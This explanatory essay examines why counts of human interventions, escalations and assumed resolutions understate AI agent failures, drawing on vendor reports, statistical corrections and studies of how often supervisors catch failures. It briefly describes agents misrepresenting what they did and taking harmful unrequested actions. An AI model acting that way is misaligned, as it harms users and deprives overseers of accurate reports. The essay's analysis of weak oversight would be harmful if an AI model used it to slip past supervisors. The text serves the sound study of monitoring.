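In auto mode, the classifier has taken over part of the supervision, and a count of human interruptions leaves that part out. This does not mean that auto mode is less safe, since the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in Anthropic's tests. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one action that the classifier refused. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change would need to include those refusals, though a classifier refusing an action is not equivalent to a programmer noticing a bug.

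The ninefold figure does measure how long a person can leave the agent alone, which is valuable. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent that he started at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. without human attention and produced three sets of proposed code changes. Zhou could only find out whether the changes were any good by reviewing them in the morning.

### Handoff, containment, deflection, resolution

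Customer service has its own vocabulary for the same kind of count. Vendors use the terms loosely, but these are the usual meanings.

| Metric | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Handoff or escalation rate | Contacts that the agent passes to a human |
| Containment rate | Contacts that end without reaching a human |
| Deflection rate | Contacts that self-service handles in place of the support team |
| Resolution rate | Contacts that the vendor's rules classify as solved |

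Containment is roughly 100% minus the handoff rate, and deflection is often the same figure, named to emphasise the saving. *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026) leads with a 72% "self-service deflection rate" for the software company Smarsh's support agent. All three rates can be calculated without checking whether the answers were right. Whether a resolution rate requires that check depends on the rules for counting a case as resolved, although the name suggests that it does.

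The rules differ even for handoffs. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the documentation for its Copilot Studio software, counts a session as escalated once the agent starts a handoff, whether or not the customer reaches anyone. It distinguishes three reasons for escalation. A "system intended" escalation follows a business rule, such as requiring a human to handle any money transfer above $25,000, and needs no investigation. A "system unintended" escalation occurs when the agent passes a limit, such as three failed attempts at a task. In the third case, the user requests the escalation. This breakdown is much more useful than the total, because a bank that lowers its limit from $25,000 to $10,000 will see more escalations even though its agent is no worse.

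Salesforce's *Agentforce Studio’s New Health Monitoring Tool Aims to Catch ‘Silent Failures’* describes escalation rate as a way to track containment and return on investment. Its "silent failures" are rising error rates, slower responses and more escalations, all of which leave a record. The tool can alert a company within minutes when many customers start asking for a human. The tool would help much less if the agent began quoting the wrong refund deadline and customers believed it.

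### When the customer leaves

A customer who stops replying may have the answer or may have given up. Microsoft's software classifies these sessions largely by the state of the conversation. When a customer stops replying to a generative agent and the session times out, it can count as abandoned if the agent was waiting for the customer's input, but it counts as "resolved implied" if nothing was pending.

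Fin, the agent whose "assumed resolutions" a customer questioned on the forum of Intercom (since renamed Fin), works in a similar way, but businesses pay for its resolutions. Under the current rules, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as an assumed resolution, while a *confirmed* one requires a reply such as "that helped". Either kind costs the business $0.99, with at most one charge per conversation.

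Fin has some safeguards. A greeting does not count as an answer, and a customer's silence after a clarifying question does not count as a resolution. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin cancels the charge. That rule does not obviously cover someone who opens a new conversation, telephones instead, or acts on a wrong answer and never finds out. According to the company's help page, a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates first.

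According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the help page for businesses that use Fin with Intercom, a business can pay for a conversation as resolved even after the customer asks for a person. This happens when the business has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without supplying it. On phone calls, by contrast, Intercom does not charge when the caller asks to speak to a person.

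The size of the error depends on how many silent customers Fin actually helped. Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations and records 650 resolutions, of which 200 are confirmed and 450 assumed. The resolution rate is 65%. If 20% of the assumed cases were failures, Fin really solved 560, or 56%, and the business paid about $89 for the 90 customers it did not help. If 40% were failures, the true rate is 47%. The invoice would be the same in both cases, but publishing confirmed and assumed resolutions separately would at least show how large the error could be.

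There is a sensible argument for charging by outcome. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, says in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that the value "comes from the outcome, not the activity". A business that paid per message would pay more for an agent that sent unnecessary messages. Fin also charges for some handoffs, when the business has written a procedure that is supposed to end with a human, so its revenue does not depend entirely on keeping people away from staff. But an outcome is harder to observe than a message, so Fin's pricing has to use the customer's silence as a proxy.

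### Salesforce's steady 32%

The *Agentic Enterprise Index* (Salesforce, 2026), published in August, is based on businesses that used Salesforce's Agentforce agents between February 2025 and April 2026. It reported that escalations to human staff were "holding steady" at 32% while the number of customer-service chats the agents handled grew 170-fold over five quarters. Salesforce concluded that the agents had consistently solved seven out of ten chats without human help.

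Across these businesses, 32% of the chats that agents handled still created work for employees, and that share stayed about the same as volume grew. For a support manager, this is arguably the most important number in the publication.

"Seven out of ten" appears to be what is left after subtracting the escalations, so it would include customers who gave up or received a wrong answer. The 32% escalation rate is therefore not evidence that the agents solved the other 68%. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has put the accuracy of the company's own agent somewhere in the 90% range, CX Dive reported. If one in ten of the unescalated chats at these businesses contained a wrong answer, about seven customers in every hundred would have left misinformed, and the escalation rate would still be 32%.

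On the index's summary page, Salesforce goes further, writing that the steady rate proves agents can grow "without degrading the customer experience". A steady rate is weak support for that. The average agent went from two skills to six during 2025, so customers were probably bringing it different problems by the end of the year. The escalation rate could stay the same if agents improved but got harder questions, or if agents got worse but customers had given up asking for a person. The same page describes the 170-fold growth as growth in the *share* of service sessions that agents handled. If so, that share began below 0.6%, and the early rates come from little more than trials.

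The sample also favours a good result. It includes only companies that had agents running in every month of the period, so a retailer that switched its agent off in December because customers were complaining would be left out. Salesforce cites other evidence, including reports from service organisations that customer satisfaction improved more than any other measure after they deployed agents. That is more relevant to the customer's experience than an escalation rate, but it is self-reported by the organisations and does not show what happened in the unescalated chats.

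### A voice bot and 45 jobs

A count of automated calls can mislead even about labour, which it ought to measure best, as Commonwealth Bank of Australia found in 2025. In late July the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles after introducing a voice bot to triage incoming calls. It had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025), calls increased and managers had to arrange overtime.

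The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reported that the bank conceded at the tribunal that workloads had risen. On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. It admitted that its original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). Staff could keep their roles, move to others or leave voluntarily.

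This does not prove that the bot failed. Calls to a bank rise for many reasons, and the bot may have dealt properly with every call it kept. The mistake was to assume that each call the bot could take would mean one fewer for the staff. Suppose employees answer 20,000 calls a week. The bot completes 2,000 of them, but 800 of those callers ring back and reach a person, and a change in interest rates brings in another 1,500 calls that the bot can't handle. The bot's report shows 2,000 contained calls, while employees now answer 20,300. Before cutting jobs, a bank would need to look at how many calls its employees still answer, and preferably compare that with a similar phone line that had no bot.

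## How far can the count be from the true failure rate?

Commonwealth Bank found its mistake because its managers could see the extra calls. Nobody sees a silent failure when it happens, so a company that treats its intervention rate as a failure rate may never learn how far apart the two are. In theory, an agent could fail on almost every task and still have an intervention rate below 1%.

### The formula

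*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of how people build and evaluate agents, lists the human intervention rate per task among its safety metrics. A short formula relates that rate to the true failure rate.

Let *p* be the share of tasks that fail, or would have failed without an intervention. Supervisors catch a share *d* of those failures, so caught failures make up *p·d* of all tasks. The other 1 − *p* of tasks are sound, and supervisors step in needlessly on a share *a* of them, which adds (1 − *p*)·*a*. The intervention rate *I* is the sum:

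*I* = *p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*a*

Silent failures make up *p*·(1 − *d*) of all tasks.

Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical tests. In their version *d* is the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and *a* is the share of healthy people who test positive by mistake. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it and solve it for *p*:

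*p* = (*I* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Researchers now also use it to account for the mistakes a language model makes when grading another model's work, as in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The correction requires *d* and *a*, but an intervention log records only *I*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

Suppose people intervene in 1% of tasks, and half of those interventions are needless. The agent might fail on 0.5% of tasks, with supervisors catching every failure, or on 10% of tasks, with supervisors catching one failure in twenty. If all the interventions were needless, the agent might never fail.

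Investigating every intervention would rule out the last possibility but not distinguish between the other two. The company would learn the product *p·d*, here 0.5%, but not how much of that low figure is due to a low failure rate and how much to poor supervision.

The investigators would also have to agree on what a failure is. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, cite Waymo simulations suggesting that about one in five of the company's reported manual disengagements would otherwise have ended in a collision. The other four in five were needless if only collisions count as failures, but many of them caught a failure if any unsafe manoeuvre counts.

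### The worse system with the better score

Suppose two systems each handle 10,000 tasks, and supervisors intervene needlessly on 0.5% of the tasks done correctly. System A fails on 2% of its tasks, and its supervisors catch 13.6% of those failures. System B fails on 1% of its tasks, and its supervisors catch half of those failures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 100 |
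| Caught failures | 27 | 50 |
| Needless interventions | 49 | 50 |
| **All interventions** | **76** | **100** |
| **Silent failures** | **173** | **50** |

System A has about a quarter fewer interventions, although it fails twice as often and has more than three times as many silent failures. The 13.6% catch rate is one that researchers have measured among people overseeing an agent, but System A would have the lower count at any catch rate below about 25%.

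If the company knew both catch rates, the correction would recover the true failure rates, 2% for System A and 1% for System B. If it assumed that System A's supervisors caught the same share of failures as System B's, it would estimate System A's failure rate at 0.5% and choose the wrong system with more confidence than before.

Small errors in *a* matter too, because needless interventions make up most of System A's count. If the company assumed *a* was 0.6% instead of 0.5%, its estimated failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.2%. At 0.7% the estimate would be 0.5%, and at 0.8% it would be negative. As Edwards and colleagues point out, an impossible estimate at least shows that the assumed values cannot be right.

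Their example is an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that the correction becomes unstable when the test is barely better than chance, that is, when *d* is close to *a*.

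A count of zero can be the least informative. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate meant to flag bad conversations flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. If a gate never reacts to a certain kind of defect, *d* and *a* are both zero, so the correction divides zero by zero and any failure rate fits the data.

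### A count that falls by itself

So far the catch rate has been fixed, but it can change while the system stays the same. Bloomfield and colleagues note that disengagements may decline over time simply because drivers come to trust a vehicle. In the table, an agent handles 10,000 tasks a month and fails on 2% of them, and supervisors needlessly interrupt 0.5% of the rest. Both rates stay constant while the supervisors' catch rate changes.

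| Month | Catch rate | Interventions | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 169 | 80 |
| 2 | 45% | 139 | 110 |
| 3 | 35% | 119 | 130 |
| 4 | 25% | 99 | 150 |
| 5 | 20% | 89 | 160 |
| 6 | 15% | 79 | 170 |

Interventions fall by more than half in six months, but the agent has not improved. The failures that people used to catch still happen and now go unnoticed, so a chart of interventions would look like steady progress.

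Growing trust would probably reduce needless interventions as well. If *a* also fell to 0.2% by the sixth month, there would be only about 50 interventions. An engineer might welcome this as a sign that users had stopped interrupting needlessly, which would be partly true.

The agent could even get worse while its score improved. If its failure rate doubled to 4% and the catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, interventions would drop from 169 to 128 while silent failures rose from 80 to 320. If we ignore needless interventions, the count falls whenever the catch rate shrinks by a larger factor than the failure rate grows.

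The catch rate can also fall for reasons other than trust. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight has become harder as AI systems have become more capable, and that people cannot reliably find an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. A supervisor who is as careful as ever may therefore catch a smaller share of failures once the agent moves from ten-line edits to whole programs. An automatic safety system can also become less effective. Zhao and colleagues point out that its chance of acting successfully depends on which failures it must handle, and these change with the driving software.

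These effects may be small in a particular case. Supervisors can also get better with practice, so the count could rise while the failure rate stays the same or even falls. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a testing programme must assess how drivers' experience affects manual disengagements and account for it. This requires information beyond the intervention log.

### The patients nobody examined

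Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem when measuring a test's accuracy. They compare the test with a more definitive examination, but often only some patients have that examination. For example, a man with a high result on a blood test for prostate cancer may have a biopsy, but a man with a low result usually doesn't, so researchers know little about how many cancers the blood test missed. This error is called *partial verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published an early method for correcting it in 1983.

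Suppose 1,000 men take a blood test and 100 test positive. All 100 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 60. Of the 900 who test negative, only 90 have a biopsy, and nine of them have cancer. Among the men who had biopsies, the test found 60 of 69 cancers, or 87%. But if the 90 men who had biopsies after a negative test are typical of all 900, the test missed about 90 cancers and found only 60 of about 150, or 40%.

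That is the Begg and Greenes correction in its simplest form. It assumes that the patients who had the definitive examination were a random sample of those with the same test result. If doctors chose the 90 men because they had symptoms, cancer would be more common among them than among the rest, and the correction would overstate how many cancers the test missed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that researchers cannot test this assumption with their data, because the information that would refute it is missing.

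For AI agents, an intervention corresponds to a positive test, and the catch rate corresponds to sensitivity. A company that investigates only interventions is like a hospital that performs biopsies only after positive results. Every failure in the company's records is one that somebody caught, so the apparent catch rate is 100%. The company could correct this if it had also examined a random sample of unflagged tasks, but not if it had examined only the unflagged tasks that led to a complaint.

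A weaker check on the unflagged cases can also mislead. de Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who could not straighten it had an X-ray, while those who could were supposed to get only a phone call about a week later. But 181 of the second group were X-rayed anyway. de Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results and found that the test was less reliable at ruling out fractures than the study had reported, and missed its target of 97%. A support team makes a similar mistake if it reviews each escalated chat in detail but accepts a customer's silence as proof that the other chats went well.

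### Bail decisions and hidden outcomes

Computer scientists usually call this the *selective labels problem*, a name from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). A label here is the known outcome of a case. If a judge grants bail, the court later learns whether the defendant returned, but if the judge refuses, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have. The judge's decision therefore determines which cases have a label, and that decision may depend on things not in the file, such as the defendant's manner in court.

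When a supervisor interrupts an agent, nobody can observe what the agent would have done. The outcome of an uninterrupted run may also go unexamined, but that gap is easier to fill because the finished work is usually still there to inspect.

Selective labels can hide failures, and they can also lead a model trained on them to look for failures in the wrong places. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients selected for an invasive heart examination. The models predicted which of these patients would need a stent or bypass, scoring 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious heart problems in the next 30 days, which is worse than chance.

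One likely reason is that doctors examined patients with normal-looking ECGs mainly when something else was alarming, such as their symptoms. A normal ECG could then look like a warning sign among the tested patients. The different outcomes in the two groups could also explain some of the drop, but models trained on heart attacks that do show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, so they probably don't explain all of it. A company that trained an error detector only on failures its users had caught would run the same risk.

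*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) gives two conditions under which researchers can correct the estimate by reweighting the labelled cases to represent all cases. The first is that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. This is doubtful for human supervisors, who react to things no log contains. The second is that every kind of case had some chance of being labelled. This fails completely when nobody ever examines an unflagged task, and no statistical adjustment can make up for that.

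Another approach is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness. Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 tasks each to a strict team and a relaxed team, both supervising the same agent. The strict team catches 150 confirmed failures and the relaxed team catches 70. Random assignment gives both teams about the same number of failures, so the relaxed team missed about 80 more than the strict team and caught at most about 47% of its failures. This comparison doesn't measure how many failures both teams would have missed.

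*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a similar result for randomised trials of decisions such as lending. Researchers can measure exactly how much better one working system classifies cases than another, even though some outcomes stay hidden for both.

Estimating the total from that difference requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the gap between strict and relaxed decision-makers is unrelated to how risky a case is. This seems unlikely for supervisors, because a strict supervisor probably differs most from a relaxed one on the doubtful cases. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong, and without this one they derive bounds instead of a single estimate.

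### The widest bounds

Suppose a company investigates every intervention but never an unflagged task. Let *c* be the share of all tasks that were caught failures. Unflagged tasks make up 1 − *I* of the total, and an unknown share *u* of them failed. The true failure rate is therefore:

*p* = *c* + *u*·(1 − *I*)

Nothing in the data restricts *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Substituting those two values gives the widest bounds:

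*c* ≤ *p* ≤ *c* + (1 − *I*)

For System A, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.27% to 99.51%. For System B, the range is 0.5% to 99.5%. The only tasks known not to have failed are those where someone intervened needlessly. If the company hasn't investigated its interventions either, it cannot rule out failure in those tasks, and the bounds are 0% and 100%.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied the same reasoning early in the pandemic. By 6 April 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a test. With no assumption about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points apart in all three places.

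They thought people knew more than this. Testing was mainly for people with symptoms or known contacts, so they assumed that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested. This assumption, and a plausible range for how often tests missed an infection, narrowed the bounds for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

The equivalent assumption for agents is that unflagged tasks fail no more often than tasks where people intervene. This holds whenever supervisors do no worse than chance (*d* ≥ *a*). It lowers the upper bound to 36% for System A, where 27 of the 76 interventions caught failures, and to about 50% for System B. These ranges are still far too wide to choose between the systems.

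Knowing a minimum catch rate would help much more. If a company could show that its supervisors catch at least 10% of failures, then *p* would be at most ten times *c*, because *c* equals *p·d*. The upper bound would fall to 2.7% for System A and 5% for System B. But the log contains no evidence for the 10%. The company could estimate *u* directly by checking a random sample of unflagged tasks.

### When the count is informative

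An intervention rate is a good basis for estimating failures if *d* and *a* are known and stable. *From case counts to probability sampling* (2026), a simulation study of disease surveillance, notes that the Rogan–Gladen correction converges on the true rate with enough data if the test's accuracy stays constant. The values must also apply to the work being supervised. A catch rate measured on short coding tasks with alert volunteers may be far too high for employees supervising an agent all afternoon.

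If *d* and *a* are stable, trends in the count are also meaningful, although the percentage change can still mislead. Suppose System B's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% while *d* stays at 50% and *a* at 0.5%. The count understates this improvement, falling by only a quarter, from about 100 interventions to 75, because the needless interventions remain.

The count is also useful for failures that are obvious to the user. If an agent stops responding, the user will almost certainly notice, so *d* is close to 100%. In an earlier set of 381 test conversations, the gate in Zhang and colleagues' study reported 121 failures, all of them cases where the agent had returned no response. In another 144 conversations the agent did respond and an AI judge noted a possible quality problem, but the gate passed every one. Its count could therefore be used to track hangs, but not to tell whether the orders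 were right.

Finally, the count can help to compare two agents, even if the exact catch rate is unknown, when the same supervisors oversee both on the same tasks or on tasks assigned at random. If *d* and *a* are equal for both agents, their intervention rates differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)·(*d* − *a*). The agent with the higher intervention rate then fails more often, apart from chance variation, as long as supervisors catch failures more often than they interrupt sound work.

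However, using the same people doesn't guarantee the same catch rate. Supervisors may trust a new version more because they know it is new. The company can prevent this by not telling them which version they are using, but it will find it harder to control for how noticeable each agent's mistakes are. If one agent's errors crash the program and the other's produce a tidy report with a wrong total, the second agent will probably have fewer interventions even if it fails just as often.

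## How often do people notice when an agent fails?

To measure how often people notice failures, researchers have to know where the failures are, so they usually plant some and count how many of them people find. People have caught as few as one in twenty planted failures and as many as three in four, depending on the task, the information they could see and how long they had been working.

### One dangerous command

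System A's catch rate of 13.6% comes from the largest of these experiments. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring.

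Only 143 testers refused the dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each refusal therefore represents about six dangerous commands early in a session and about 20 later on.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and session length did not affect its block rate. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

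With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

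The experiment also covered only one kind of failure, a command whose danger was visible in its text. And Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default.

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and 5% figures come from different people. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to show the command. If people who rush get through more prompts, part of the fall may reflect who the testers were rather than how tired they had become.

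Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work, and a language model did the grading.

### Approving 97% of requests

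An approval rate of 97% may mean that many users are clicking by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

If 100 of 10,000 requests are dangerous, a careful user might reject all 100, plus 200 harmless requests that he or she does not want. A careless user might reject 14 of the dangerous requests and 286 harmless ones. Both users would approve 97% of requests, so the approval rate would not show which one was careful. The planted command was informative because everyone knew the right answer to it.

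The 97% also leaves out the requests users no longer see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

Claude Code users are much less agreeable about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. This makes it hard to argue that they accept whatever the agent proposes. But a user can reject a plan because another approach seems better, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch failures either.

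A plan also gives the user more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. The most common design, a raw command on a single line, is among the least informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but the user would have to open the script to find out what it does. Of the 290 reports in that study, 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not make the command's effects clear, so attention alone would not have helped much.

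Of the 107 programmers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one interviewee said. Yet 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. In Anthropic's experiment, 14% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. They were different people, but more of them should have refused if they were as careful as these programmers said they were.

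People can do much better when the requests are few and clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal assistant for a day. In one version, 34 participants each approved or denied 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants blocked 59.6% of those and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

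The prompts were in plain language and stated the recipient, data or amount involved. Participants spent about eight seconds on each decision and finished after 18 decisions, long before the point at which Anthropic's testers did worst.

Yan's figure of 59.6% may understate how often people noticed that the assistant had gone too far, because some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

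Yan also tested a version in which participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask first, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, but felt no less in control than the others.

### Feeling careful and finding the bug

A dangerous command appears on the screen, but an agent's mistake can also be hidden in code that looks finished and passes its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find such mistakes. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect that the automatic checks supplied with the task did not catch. In the remaining two, the code visibly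 failed those checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned all participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified visible failures, but give no separate catch rate for them. Participants could hardly have ignored those failures, because they had to pass the checks before handing over their work. Other tasks had correct code, so there was no defect to find.

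The 39% is an average over very different defects. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine of 12 participants caught the mistake. In a scheduling task, the code merged back-to-back classes, and only one of 12 caught it. Average confidence was similar, at 4.5 out of 5 for billing and 4.1 for scheduling. Across all six tasks, the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, but average confidence ranged only from 3.8 to 4.5. Participants who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

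Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people tend to conflate. *Perceived oversight* is how careful and successful people think they have been. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do, such as reading code, running examples and questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is finding the defect and fixing it.

In the billing task, for example, one participant might run the supplied example, see the expected total and feel satisfied. Another might test a cancelled charge, which is a sensible check but gives the right answer despite the defect. Testing exposes the mistake only if someone enters a charge and an equal refund, then notices that the balance is not zero.

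The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, which brings the total to 28. The biggest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

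If a company counted every extra check as proof of supervision, it would report supervision in 92% of these cases, even though participants fixed only 39% of the defects. Counting the four people who recognised a defect but did not fix it would raise the catch rate to 45%.

Time spent was a better indicator than confidence of whether participants had resolved a silent defect. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved one and 5.8 minutes when they did not, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair itself. Those who resolved the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An activity tracker that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could therefore misclassify the best reviewers as inattentive.

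More skilled programmers also resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Even 39% may overstate how often people catch a failure when they have no reason to expect a trap. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and their catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. The first-round rate is probably closer to how often people notice failures without a warning. But the exercises were short and had little at stake, and participants might have checked a real billing system more carefully.

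### Reaction times only include drivers who reacted

Early studies of self-driving cars were much more reassuring. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, found that test drivers in California took control an average of 0.83 seconds after a disengagement. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, cite estimates from 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, compared with the average of 1.13 seconds that drivers of ordinary cars take to brake.

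These figures don't show that test drivers noticed most failures. The California DMV measured reaction time from when the driver received an alert about a technology failure to when they took manual control, so a case could have a reaction time only if the driver received an alert and responded to it.

Suppose self-driving cars fail 100 times. The cars detect 60 of the failures and alert their drivers, who take over in an average of 0.85 seconds. The drivers notice another 20 without an alert, so their reactions can't be timed from one. Nobody notices the last 20. The 0.85-second average covers only the 60 failures with alerts, so it would be the same if 2,000 failures had gone unnoticed. It also doesn't show how often drivers look away from the road, as Uber's test driver did before a fatal crash in 2018.

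Reaction times also vary much more outside these reports. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of takeover research, the mean time ranges from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averages 2.72 seconds. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when busy with something else. At 30 mph, a car travels about 11 metres in 0.83 seconds and 36 metres in 2.72 seconds.

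When an automated vehicle fails without an alert, the driver must first notice that something is wrong. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* treats this as a separate problem from responding to a takeover request. Researchers studying silent failures need to report how many drivers never responded, as well as how quickly the others did.

Even then, a missing response can be ambiguous. In *Under pressure*, a driving-simulator study, the car's turn signals failed without warning. At least 32 drivers experienced this, and only six took over. Some of the others may have noticed the problem but decided they didn't need to steer. Nine drivers took over after an explicit failure, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

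### Complacency and fatigue

Researchers worried about these problems long before language models. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains, the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied *complacency*, the loss of vigilance that Zhao and colleagues expected in test drivers whose cars rarely fail. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described how operators of automated systems fall "out of the loop" and lose track of what is happening.

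Complacency and approval fatigue both make people catch fewer of an agent's failures. People become complacent when the agent keeps doing well. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Fatigue comes from having to make many decisions, and it can affect someone who doesn't trust the agent at all. Asking for fewer approvals should reduce fatigue, but it would not cure complacency, and long stretches without a problem might make complacency worse.

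A visible mistake can restore attention, though perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may be enough to make people relax, but the evidence is only suggestive because just six people contributed to the second figure.

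People may also miss failures because they are rare. Experiments on visual search have found that people often miss targets that seldom appear, and most of the AI studies make failures far more common than they would be in a usable product. In Yan's simulation, 39% of the actions were excessive, and participants blocked 60% of them. Dissanayake and colleagues put a silent defect in a third of the tasks, and participants resolved 39% of the defects. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session and refused it 14% of the time. Catch rates were lower where failures were rarer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute this to rarity. Still, a company that measures its catch rate with frequent planted failures should expect a lower rate in daily use.

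The catch rate also depends on the kind of failure. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), the failures that participants rated as easier to notice tended to be the ones more of them had experienced. Those failures may be more common, but people also can't report failures they didn't notice. Participants rated some failures as both serious and hard to notice, such as an agent misrepresenting what it had done.

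### Can AI reviewers do better?

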